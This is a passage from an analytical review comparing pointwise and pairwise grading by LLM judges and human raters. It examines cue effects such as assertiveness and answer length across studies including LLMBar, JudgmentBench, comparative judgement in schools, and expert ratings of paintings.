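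The researchers' leaderboard test has a similar problem. They ranked the six models by the judges' verdicts, made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, and ranked all six again. Those three models rose sharply in the pairwise ranking and less in the pointwise one. However, the original pointwise ranking put GPT-4 in the bottom three, although it was probably the strongest of the six. A ranking may be hard to manipulate partly because the scores behind it barely reflect the quality of the answers.

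### Assertive answers that break the rules

Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring relative weight. For each IFEval request, they produced one answer that followed all three formatting rules and others that broke one, two or all three. They then made only the flawed answers assertive. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B judged them against the correct answer.

Without the cue, judges usually identified the better answer in both formats, especially when the other answer broke several rules. When the flawed answers sounded assertive, pointwise accuracy hardly changed, but pairwise accuracy fell substantially, most of all for answers that broke one or two rules.

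More decisive judging can't easily explain this fall in accuracy. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time in pointwise grading when the flawed answer is assertive. In the scoring model, the correct answer then has a net lead of about 2.2. If pairwise grading doubled the weights on both quality and the cue, the lead would double to 4.4, and the judge would be right 99% of the time. Accuracy fell instead, so the cue probably gained weight relative to quality.

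Pairwise grading also gives the judge more to do, because it has to check three rules in each of two answers, apparently without writing out its reasoning first. That extra work could raise b/a by reducing the weight on quality, even if an assertive tone became no more attractive. But pairwise judges did well on the same task when the flawed answer had an ordinary tone, so the extra work is probably not the whole explanation.

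The experiment varied one cue and used a criterion that a program can check. A judge asked which answer is better overall might reasonably give some credit for a confident tone, but these judges were told to consider only the formatting rules.

### Ordinary pairs and misleading pairs

*The Comparative Trap* compares the formats on ordinary MT-Bench answers and on 319 of the misleading LLMBar pairs. These are the percentages of verdicts that agreed with human verdicts:

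| Judge | MT-Bench, pointwise | MT-Bench, pairwise | LLMBar, pointwise | LLMBar, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

With pairwise grading, all four judges did better on ordinary pairs but worse on misleading ones. The researchers compare the judge to an interviewer choosing between two candidates for a technical job. Seeing both can help if they speak equally well, but if one is more fluent, the interviewer may overlook the other's better technical skills.

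The results for a fifth judge, Llama 3.1 8B, are inconsistent. One table in the published version of *The Comparative Trap* gives its pairwise accuracy on LLMBar as 48.6%, well below its pointwise accuracy of 61.4%. Another table gives the pairwise figure as 61.4%, which would mean the format made no difference. An earlier version of the paper has the same mismatch. The second table also breaks the result down by type of pair, and the parts add up to 61.4%, so the figure may be a real result with the wrong label. On MT-Bench, a chart shows this judge doing 12.6 points better with pointwise grading, while the other four did better with pairwise grading.

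The way the researchers handled ties exaggerates the pairwise advantage on MT-Bench. Their pointwise judges gave whole-number scores, and equal scores counted as an error whenever people had preferred one answer. The researchers also tried 358 pairs without human ties, from the chat section of the RewardBench test set, and used probability-weighted scores, which rarely tie. Pairwise grading still did better for all four judges. Its lead was smaller for GPT-4o (about 4 points, compared with 17 on MT-Bench) and GPT-4 (7 instead of 13), but larger for GPT-3.5 Turbo (12 instead of 9). The pairs were different, so ties may not explain all of these changes.

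In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) used only the MT-Bench pairs on which human judges were unanimous, and counted a tie as half right. With weighted scores, GPT-4o was right 83.2% of the time pointwise and 85.9% pairwise, a gap of less than 3 points. Most of the 17-point gap between the two formats in the other study was therefore probably due to ties and the choice of pairs.

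The disadvantage on LLMBar may be exaggerated too. Zeng and colleagues kept a misleading pair only if ChatGPT-based judges mostly got it wrong when comparing the two answers side by side. This selection makes side-by-side comparison look worse, because other formats make partly different mistakes. Consistent with this, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model most closely related to those judges, had the largest drop, while GPT-4o lost only 2 points.

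Accuracy could also fall without any change in relative weight if some pairs are easy and others hard. Suppose a judge is always right on 70% of pairs and right 27% of the time on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 78%. Doubling both weights leaves accuracy on the easy pairs unchanged but lowers it to 12% on the hard ones, so overall accuracy falls to 74%. This could explain a drop as small as GPT-4's, but it is a less convincing explanation for GPT-4o mini, which lost 10 points.

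### Judges that describe the flaw and ignore it

The researchers also asked pairwise judges to describe each answer's strengths and weaknesses before choosing. They read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts, and 64 correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer. If the judge can name the flaw, it errs by giving the flaw too little weight. Evaluability would instead predict that judges neglect an attribute because they can't tell whether it is good or bad.

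The evidence for this is limited, because the researchers did the marking themselves and had asked the judge for weaknesses, so it could have mentioned the right one by chance. They report no similar count for pointwise judges. One of their examples is also debatable. In it, the user wants a witty headline that summarises a study in which eating spinach increased intelligence. The judge chose "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!" over a headline that asks whether spinach is the new brain food or just another leafy green. People had preferred the second headline, but it is easy to see why someone would choose the first.

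Four of the six judges tested with this method were less accurate on the misleading pairs when they explained before choosing. The proposed remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge write about each answer separately before comparing them.

### Close scores and unstable verdicts

A judge that picks a winner after giving two answers nearly equal scores may be inventing a difference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) argues that this happens often. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini judged pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, 50 times in each format. Their average scores for the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points, respectively, on a ten-point scale. In pairwise grading, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on that pair. Yagubyan calls this a flip rate, but it measures how often a judge disagrees with itself when no cue has been added.

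The instability was concentrated in certain tasks. On 14 of the 29 tasks, only 2.9% of verdicts differed from the majority, compared with an average of 23.6% on the other 15. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, reduced the overall rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

The small differences in score are weaker evidence of equal quality than they seem. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6. If two answers were equally good, their averages over 50 scores would typically differ by about 0.1 points by chance, and the observed gaps were two to four times that. The significance test measured whether one model's answers scored higher across all 29 tasks, so it could have found no difference even if each model had clearly won on half of them.

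These figures suggest that the pairwise verdicts were less noisy than the scores, which would make the effects of both quality and cues easier to see. GPT-4.1 mini had an average gap of 0.36 points. With that gap and the noise in the scores, comparing two single scores would favour the lower-rated answer about a third of the time, ignoring rounding. In pairwise comparisons, the model departed from its majority verdict only 13.9% of the time.

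### What pointwise ties conceal

A larger test suggests that LLM judges can often pick the better answer even when they give both the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers to requests from Arena. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of pairs. When it compared the two answers directly, it called a tie in only 3.9% of pairs.

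GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When it compared the answers in these pairs directly, it picked the one with the higher reference score 78.5% of the time. If it had been inventing differences, it would have been right about half the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the reference scores were close to 94.1% when they were far apart, so its choices evidently reflected real differences that its scores didn't show.

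Equal scores mean different things in this study and in the experiment with formatting rules. A judge that gives most pairs the same score looks robust if the researcher has made the answers equally good, but it misses real differences if the answers vary in quality. Landesberg counted ties as half right and found that GPT-5's overall accuracy rose from 60.5% to 80.6% when it compared answers instead of scoring them.

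This doesn't show that pairwise grading reduces cue-driven bias. The reference scores came with the dataset and are only a proxy for quality. If they partly reward length or confidence, a judge with the same preferences will appear accurate. The 7,000 pairs also include 500 in which one answer was deliberately bad. Pairwise grading also lost its advantage when the task was to pick the best of four answers with a fixed amount of computing. Comparing every pair then did worse than scoring each answer, both for GPT-4.1 mini and in a pilot with GPT-5.

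### Better order or better placement

Pairwise grading could improve verdicts by putting answers in a better order or just by spreading them further apart. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, separated these effects using submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They had GPT-4o mini either score each paper from 1 to 10 or compare papers in pairs, and turned the comparisons into ratings with the Elo system used in chess.

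Direct scores and pairwise ratings ranked a sample of 232 papers, chosen to cover the full range of quality, about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.41 with human reviewers' scores. But 97% of the direct scores were between 6 and 8. With a pass mark of 6, direct scoring rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while the pairwise ratings rejected 66.4%.

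The researchers then ran both methods on all 11,513 submissions with reviewer scores. They adjusted each method's pass mark so that it rejected 59.5% of papers, the share that human reviewers had scored below 6. The table shows agreement with the reviewers beyond chance, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | Pass mark of 6 | Adjusted pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scores | 0.004 | 0.112 |
| Pairwise ratings | 0.076 | 0.079 |

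Changing the pass mark doesn't alter the order of the papers, so the poor result for direct scoring came from where its scores fell on the scale. Part of the pairwise advantage also came from the researchers stretching the pairwise ratings to fill the scale from 1 to 10 while leaving the direct scores alone. After the adjustment, direct scoring did slightly better, with about a quarter as many calls to the model. But agreement was poor with both methods, and rejecting every paper would have been correct more often than either.

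This differs from the result for GPT-5, whose pairwise verdicts seemed to order answers considerably better than its scores. The tasks may explain the difference, because two answers to one question cover much of the same material, so a judge can compare them point by point and notice an omission, while two papers on unrelated subjects offer fewer direct comparisons. Pairwise verdicts, unlike scores, can also be circular. Tripathi and colleagues found that two Llama 3 judges preferred one answer to a second and the second to a third, but failed to prefer the first to the third, in 10.8% and 7.6% of cases.

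### Showing both answers and scoring each one

Most of these comparisons change the display and the response scale together. They don't include the condition described earlier, in which the judge sees both answers and scores each one, so they can't separate the effects of the two changes.

Wang and colleagues included that condition as well as the usual two, although they were mainly studying how to turn a judge's probabilities into a verdict. Their results for RewardBench's "Chat Hard" section are the most useful here, because most of its pairs come from LLMBar. These are the percentages of correct verdicts, using weighted averages of the judge's possible responses and no written explanation:

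| Judge | One answer shown, scored | Both shown, each scored | Both shown, one chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 70.8 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.8 | 45.0 | 44.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.1 | 39.3 | 36.3 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 54.4 | 43.0 | 50.7 |

Showing both answers together reduced accuracy by 9 to 14 points for all four judges, even though they still gave scores. It also reduced accuracy for all four when they wrote an explanation before scoring. Asking the judges to choose an answer instead of scoring both raised accuracy by 8 or 9 points for GPT-4o and Prometheus and lowered it by 1 to 3 points for the other two. On these pairs, the harm seems to come from seeing the answers together, and having to choose between them sometimes reduces that harm.

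On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, the same change of display raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8% and Mistral's from 74.0% to 80.4%, and hardly affected the other two models. Showing a second answer therefore appears to help on ordinary pairs but hurt when the worse answer is more polished. This fits a rise in b/a in the scoring model, because relying more on polish does little harm when the better answer is usually at least as polished.

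The selection of the LLMBar pairs remains a concern, but it doesn't easily explain GPT-4o's results. Because Zeng and colleagues selected pairs that judges got wrong when choosing between two answers, GPT-4o should have done worst when choosing. Instead, it did almost as well when choosing as when scoring answers one at a time, and much worse when scoring both together. The prompts for the three conditions also differed in wording, which may explain some of the gap. The experiment didn't vary any single cue, which would have been the most direct way to measure that cue's weight.

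Two other studies include a condition where the judge sees several items and scores each one. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o mini score papers in groups of five. The rank correlation with reviewers' scores was 0.39, slightly below the 0.42 for papers scored alone. Seeing other papers didn't make the judge much stricter, and its scores were still about 2 points too high on average. The group scores predicted later citations better than the other methods, even after adjustment for the human reviews, but that analysis covers only 126 papers.

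Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained versions of the same Llama models to score one answer, to score two answers together, to choose between two answers, or to both score and choose between two. All versions learned from the same 22,000 pairs. The design separates the effect of seeing one or two answers from the effect of giving scores or a choice. But each version learned its own way of judging, so a difference between them would show what developers can achieve by training for each format, and might not match how an ordinary judge reacts when the format changes.

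| Study | One item scored | Several shown, each scored | Two shown, one chosen | Does it test misleading polish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripathi and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with added cues |
| *The Comparative Trap* | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with LLMBar pairs |
| Yagubyan | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Landesberg | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Huang and Zhou | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly with LLMBar pairs |

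### Amounts of money rated alone and together

The clearest evidence that LLMs respond to joint evaluation as people do comes from a study that didn't involve grading. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked LLMs to rate, from −50 to +50, how they would feel about winning or losing amounts between £0.20 and £12. In the separate condition, each amount had its own prompt. In the joint condition, the model rated all 40 gains and losses from a single list. In an intermediate condition, the model rated one amount at a time with its earlier ratings visible.

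They described the ratings with a curve:

rating = k × amount^r

If r is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating. If r is close to 0, the model barely distinguishes a large gain from a small one. Only GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 took part in all three conditions, and these were their values of r:

| Condition | Gains and losses in pounds | Rises and falls in a share price |
|---|---|---|
| Each amount rated alone | 0.16 to 0.20 | 0.26 to 0.43 |
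| Earlier ratings visible | 0.34 to 0.56 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| All amounts rated together | 0.87 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

When the models rated sums of money separately, a gain ten times as large raised the rating by only about half, but when they rated the sums together, it multiplied the rating by more than nine. This closely resembles Hsee's experiment with the applicant Jane. When a model rates a single amount, its rating depends mostly on whether the amount is a gain or a loss, because it has no range to compare the amount with. Showing it the range lets it use the whole scale.

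In the joint condition, the models also wrote all their ratings in one numbered list, which might itself encourage them to spread the numbers out. The middle condition helps check for this because the models still rated one amount at a time. Their ratings also became more sensitive to the amount in this condition, though less so than in the joint condition.

The match with Hsee's work meets the stricter definition of a shared heuristic, because the same change in conditions makes both people and these LLMs more sensitive to a number. It doesn't show that people and the LLMs use the same process. The models' ratings in the separate condition were also flatter than the curves researchers usually find for people, although those curves are estimated from people's choices, not ratings.

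An amount of money is more like an answer's length than its correctness, because a judge can see both the amount and the length directly. The result suggests that an LLM judge might respond more strongly to differences in length when it sees two answers together, as evaluability would predict. However, the models saw 40 amounts, while a pairwise judge sees only two lengths. None of the format experiments varied length alone, and Tripathi and colleagues' dense rewrites also changed vocabulary.

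### Whether newer models behave the same way

The tests that combine a change of format with misleading polish mostly used models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-5, released in 2025, is the newest judge in the comparisons of graded answers above, and Landesberg didn't vary any cues. In the cue studies described earlier, Peng and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol only in pairwise grading. Walsh and Ivan used GPT-5 models only to mark answers one at a time.

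Some evidence suggests that the format matters less for better judges. When judges switched to pairwise grading on the misleading pairs in *The Comparative Trap*, GPT-3.5 Turbo did 16 points worse, GPT-4 5 points worse and GPT-4o 2 points worse. Newer judges may also lose less information when they score answers one at a time. Landesberg found that, among answers to the same request, GPT-5.2's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the reference scores, compared with 0.27 for GPT-5 in the larger test.

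But a judge that recognises nearly every misleading answer in LLMBar will score well in either format, even if a side-by-side display still makes it rely more on polish. Testing current models would require pairs that are difficult for them, preferably chosen without using either format.

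## Experiments that change the format for human raters

Because people remember answers they have already judged, researchers usually give the two formats to different people, or give each person different tasks in each format. This makes the results harder to interpret than those for LLM judges, because a disagreement between formats may be due to differences between the people.

### How often ratings and choices disagree

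In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had thirteen crowd workers rate short answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model, one at a time on a scale of 1 to 7. Another thirteen chose between two answers or called them equal. The researchers combined three workers' verdicts on each item and checked whether the higher-rated answer was also the one people chose. They did the same with verdicts from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

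Ratings and choices disagreed on 59% of 500 pairs for people and 58% of 42,000 pairs for GPT-3.5. The paper's tables allow a finer breakdown:

| Ratings compared with choices | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| A tie in both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| A tie in one and a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreements involve a tie. When both formats produced a winner, the winner was the same 66% of the time for people and 62% for GPT-3.5.

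The method itself produced many of the ties. In the paper's examples, the average ratings are rounded to whole numbers, so averages of 5.7 and 6.3 would count as equal. GPT-3.5 could not declare a tie when it compared answers. The researchers recorded one whenever swapping the order of the answers changed its choice, which happened in 47% of pairs. Those ties reflect the model's sensitivity to order rather than judgments that two answers were equally good.

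People also disagree within a single format. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's choices with the majority choice of the other three and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, people's ratings and choices agreed 63.1% of the time, so changing the format made about as much difference as changing the person. Format could still have a real effect, because the ratings and choices each combined three people's verdicts, and two combined verdicts should agree more closely than one worker and a group.

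In an experiment described in an appendix, raters saw both answers and scored each one, a condition missing from most experiments on LLM judges. These scores ordered the answers differently from separate scores in 58% of 500 pairs. Both conditions used the same scale, so the display may have caused the difference. But a second group scoring answers separately might have disagreed with the first nearly as often, because individual ratings varied a lot relative to the gaps between answers. One worker's rating differed from the combined rating of three others by 1.08 points on average, while the two answers' ratings were only 1.58 points apart even in pairs where ratings and choices agreed on a winner.

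### Density and accuracy

According to the paper's abstract, people rate denser answers higher but prefer accuracy when they compare two answers. That would fit the evaluability hypothesis, because comparison would shift weight from density, which is easy to see, to accuracy, which is harder to judge. However, two of the paper's examples show the opposite.

In one example, the task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words using the word "peeling". Neither answer did this properly. The longer one contained a short story about two people and an orange, and two of the three people who compared the answers preferred it. One of them liked that it "manages to make a riddle out of it" and found the other answer boring. The people who scored the longer answer on its own noticed that it broke several rules and gave it a 2. The shorter answer got a 4.

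In the other example, the request was to explain what *Age of Empires* is, using a supplied text. One answer copied the text until it ran out of space, and the other summarised it. All three people who compared the answers preferred the copy because it had more information. People who scored the answers separately gave the copy a 4 and the summary a 5, and two of them objected that the copy didn't summarise the text. A third example is less clear, because two of the people comparing answers based their choice on the instructions.

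The researchers collected explanations for 50 requests but don't report how many showed each pattern. In their numerical analysis, which didn't measure density or accuracy, ratings and choices conflicted more often when two answers were close in quality. People sometimes gave different reasons in the two formats, but the evidence doesn't show which format favours dense answers.

Length had no visible effect in either format. The answers people chose and the ones they rejected both averaged 49.5 words, and longer answers did not get higher ratings. This differs from the Arena results, perhaps because the 128-token limit on Alpaca's answers left them little room to look thorough.

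The format also changed which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to 553 new requests. People compared these answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Randomly selected Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time, compared with 39.2% for those picked by the ratings model and 45.1% for those picked by the choices model. When people scored the answers separately, the two reward models produced similar gains of 5.0 and 4.3 points.

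GPT-3.5 supplied the training verdicts, and people judged the answers in the test. Some feature of the answers therefore seems to have helped them in comparisons by both GPT-3.5 and people, but not in people's ratings. It could be a cue that attracts both kinds of judge, or a real difference in quality that the ratings didn't capture.

### Lawyers with rubrics and lawyers comparing

The answers in *JudgmentBench* are much closer to professional work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them from prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions, such as precision and completeness. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each level and either scored all three with a rubric or compared them in three pairs, with no ties allowed. Each lawyer alternated between the two methods but never used both on the same task.

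| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that matched the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The first row counts tied rubric scores as half right. Its gap of 12.7 points has a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 18.6, so comparison has a clear advantage. The advantage looks even larger in the second row because it pools the lawyers' judgments. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels within a task. If each independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the better answer, the majority will choose it about 93% of the time.

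Different rubrics might have worked better. Legal experts had written these for another benchmark, and some had only two or three criteria. When the researchers compared answers of different levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The rubrics did mostly cover relevant qualities, since 80% of the items in a sample of five rubrics matched one of the six dimensions, usually completeness.

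The experiment also changes several things at once. The rubric group scored one answer at a time against written criteria, while the comparison group chose between two answers without criteria. Lawyers using the rubric also scored three answers to the same task in a row, so they could compare them from memory. The result helps someone choose between these two methods, but it is weaker evidence of how separate and joint evaluation differ.

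The evaluability hypothesis predicts that experts should gain less from comparison than novices, and the data weakly support this. Comparisons matched the intended order more often than rubrics did, by 5 percentage points among lawyers with at least 20 years' experience and by 19 among those with four to seven years. But the most experienced group had only seven lawyers, and the gap was 17 points for those with 12 to 15 years, so it does not shrink steadily with experience. The most experienced lawyers also matched the intended order least often when comparing, at 55.7%. Perhaps they disagreed with the prompt's standard of excellent work, or were less impressed by whatever made those answers look excellent.

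All eight LLM judges in the study also did better when comparing answers. GPT-5.4 matched the intended order 59.9% of the time in comparisons and 42.7% with the rubric. The gap was much larger for Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 89.0% in comparisons and 46.5% with the rubric. Deductions for faults explain much of GPT-5.4's poor result with the rubric. It gave better answers more points for meeting criteria but also took more points off, an average of 3.0 from excellent answers and 1.9 from intermediate ones. Longer answers may have offered more places to find fault. Without deductions, its rubric scores put excellent above intermediate in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing deductions made little difference for the lawyers.

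### Making the weaker answer longer

In the original pairs, the better answer was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Lawyers therefore chose the longer answer at almost exactly the same rate as they chose the better one, 66.9%.

The lawyers also worked quickly. At the median pace, three comparisons would take about six minutes, which is hardly enough time to read three legal documents closely when half the pairs differed in length by roughly 600 words or more. The researchers accept that shortcuts such as favouring longer answers may partly explain the speed. Haste can't be the whole explanation, though, because lawyers chose the better answer more often on tasks that took them longer than the median (70.8%, compared with 64.9% on the quicker ones).

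To test the role of length, the researchers reversed it. They kept the excellent answer and had the same model write a new version of the weaker one that was longer by as much as the old one had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,400, the new target was 2,600. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again:

| Pair | Judgments | Chose the excellent answer before | Chose it after |
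|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

After the change, lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell by 26.7 points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1), and they chose the supposedly weaker answer more often than not.

The researchers split the original preference into two parts. L is the part that goes with length, and Q is everything else that favours the excellent answer:

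before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2L, so L is 13.3 points. Adding them gives 100 + 2Q, so Q is 7.0 points. About two-thirds of the excellent answers' original lead over 50% is therefore associated with length. If both answers were equally long, the excellent one would win 57% of the time.

The intervals are wide, running from 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and from 0.7 to 13.2 for Q. The share of the lead left after removing length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they account for differences between the 12 lawyers but not for correlation between judgments of the same task.

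The calculation assumes that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. It also assumes that rewriting the weaker answer changed only its length. The second assumption is harder to accept, because a model that has to write nearly twice as many words may well add useful analysis. Suppose this analysis alone took 10 points from the excellent answer. L would then be 8.3 points and Q would be 12.0, so most of the original lead would come from quality. If the extra words were padding that made the answer worse by the same amount, L would be 18.3 and Q only 2.0. Rewriting the weaker answer at its original length would have shown how much rewriting alone changes verdicts.

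L, too, measures more than bias. Legal work often has to cover exceptions and unlikely cases, which takes space, so a lawyer who prefers a longer memo may be rewarding its coverage. The instruction to write excellent work included completeness, and L partly reflects that completeness.

The size of the difference in length hardly mattered in the original data. Lawyers chose the better answer in 64.0% of pairs in the quarter closest in length and 65.7% in the quarter furthest apart. They may have noticed which answer was longer but given little weight to how much longer it was. This is roughly what we would expect from distinction bias, since a small difference can look important when two options are side by side. But without a separate reversal for close and distant pairs, it is unclear how much of either figure is due to length.

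### What the rubric might have done with length

After the reversal, the lawyers compared the new answers in pairs but did not score them with a rubric. The experiment therefore shows that length probably influenced comparisons, but not whether it had a larger effect on comparisons than on rubric scores.

The original rubric scores can't fill this gap, because the longer answer was almost always the one intended to be better. In the hiring experiment by Bohnet and colleagues, gender was unrelated to performance, so their effects could be separated. The rubric scores here matched the intended order only 54.2% of the time, so they followed both quality and length less closely than the comparisons did.

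Several rubrics would produce the same 54.2%. In the table below, the first row applies the two-thirds split to all the original comparisons, and the other rows are hypothetical. The figures for quality and length are percentage points above or below 50%.

| Judgments | Quality | Length | Original result | Expected result after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5.8 | 11.1 | 66.9% | 45% |
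| A rubric that weakens both equally | 1.4 | 2.8 | 54.2% | 49% |
| A rubric that ignores length | 4.2 | 0 | 54.2% | 54% |
| A rubric that keeps quality and penalises length | 5.8 | −1.6 | 54.2% | 57% |

In the second row, b/a is the same for the rubric as for comparisons, and the rubric only adds noise. In the last row, rubric scores track quality as well as comparisons do and look worse only because they don't reward length. Having lawyers score the lengthened answers with the rubric could help tell these cases apart, but separating 49% from 54% would take far more than 300 judgments.

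*JudgmentBench* is therefore consistent with Tripathi and colleagues' finding that comparison makes LLM judges easier to mislead. Tripathi and colleagues added a cue to the worse answer, while the better answer had the most obvious cue in the original legal pairs. A format that makes judges give more weight to length will look more accurate on the legal pairs and less accurate on Tripathi and colleagues' pairs.

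### Comparative judgement in education

Schools and exam boards have studied pairwise grading for much longer, under the name comparative judgement. Teachers or examiners compare many pairs of essays, and a statistical model such as Bradley-Terry turns their choices into scores. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, note that its advocates think people are better at comparing things than at judging one alone. They add that researchers have studied the technique relatively little, even though it is used in high-stakes tests.

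Much of the evidence concerns reliability, which is roughly how closely other judges would reproduce the same ranking, with 1 as a perfect score. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) combined 49 assessments. Reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37, far more than are used for most decisions about a single AI answer.

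Steedle and Ferrara (2016), in *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*, had raters compare pairs of essays on two topics. A comparison took 94 seconds on average, while scoring an essay with a rubric took 119. With about nine judgments per essay, reliability was above 0.80. The comparison results also correlated slightly more closely than rubric scores did with a multiple-choice writing test. This correlation is better evidence than reliability that the comparisons measure writing quality, because students can't raise a multiple-choice score by writing more. Length could still have affected the judgments, since stronger students may also write longer essays.

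Comparative judgement may work well partly because it collects more data. Benton and Gallacher analysed English essays from GCSEs, the exams pupils in England take at about 16, and tested how well scores from marking and from comparative judgement predicted results in other assessments. Marks became better predictors when several people marked each essay and when the researchers combined the marks with a statistical model. They concluded that any advantage of comparative judgement could come from collecting many judgments and combining them well, rather than from seeing two essays together.

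Exam researchers have also edited cues in students' answers while keeping the mark the same. For *The effect of manipulating features of examinees' scripts on their perceived quality*, Bramley (2012) prepared two versions of each of 40 chemistry exam papers. Bramley improved the spelling and grammar in some papers, and in others replaced wrong answers with blank spaces or blank spaces with wrong answers. Colleagues copied out both versions of a paper in the same handwriting, and six experienced examiners ranked sets of papers without seeing the marks.

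*Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022) reports that better spelling and grammar had little influence, but papers with blanks ranked lower than papers with wrong answers. The gap was equivalent to about two marks out of 60 and was not statistically significant. In ordinary marking, a blank and a wrong answer both earn nothing. Judges ranking whole papers may have penalised blanks more, perhaps because a blank is visible at a glance. Judges comparing AI answers could similarly rank one that admits ignorance below one that is confidently wrong.

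Handwriting seems to matter less here than in the older studies of school marking. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* cites a study by Suto and Novaković in which handwriting did not much influence any of several methods of judging exam papers, including paired comparisons and ranking. Experienced examiners may have learned to discount handwriting, or may know the subject well enough not to rely on it. Other studies have found no effect of handwriting on the marks that trained examiners give to single papers, so the result can't be attributed to comparison.

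Asking judges what they noticed is less informative than changing the format. *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements* describes pilot exercises in which examiners seldom mentioned superficial features. Bramley notes that examiners may avoid mentioning handwriting because doing so would cast doubt on their expertise, and that they may not know what influenced them.

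### Experts who rate and compare paintings

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, avoided the problem of comparing different people by having the same specialists both rate and compare artworks. They recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting to judge 150 works, 50 in each of three categories, with five specialists judging each category. The specialists first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on composition, colour, brush technique, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings on the same five qualities.

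The experts agreed more closely when they made comparisons than when they gave ratings. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges produce the same ranking and close to 0 when their rankings have nothing in common. W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

This comparison favours the pairwise format, because each expert rated a painting once on each quality but compared it with about 24 others. In a fairer test, Zhao and colleagues also turned the ratings into verdicts on the same pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared paintings directly and 28.7% when the verdicts came from their ratings. The coarse scale probably explains some of that gap. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 to 81% of paintings, which leaves many pairs tied, while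 another did so for 10%.

The order of the two phases may also have helped the comparisons, because the experts always rated first and so already knew the paintings when they compared them. On the other hand, they could look at reference paintings for each score throughout the rating phase, which should have made single paintings easier to evaluate. The comparisons took about 108 hours of work in total, against 7 for the ratings.

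Comparing paintings increased experts' agreement most for overall quality and artistic conception, and least for colour. The evaluability hypothesis predicts this if artistic conception is harder than colour to judge from one painting. But experts could also have agreed more because comparison drew their attention to the same easily noticed feature, such as the amount of detail. The researchers didn't alter any feature of the paintings, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

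### When a shared cue produces agreement

Judges can agree because they all recognise quality or because they all respond to the same cue, and scores for agreement and reliability are high in either case.

A small extension of the scoring model shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the scores judges give vary for three reasons: real quality, a cue that is unrelated to quality, and random noise that differs from judge to judge. When n judges' scores are averaged,

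reliability = (variance from quality + variance from cue) / (variance from quality + variance from cue + variance from noise / n)

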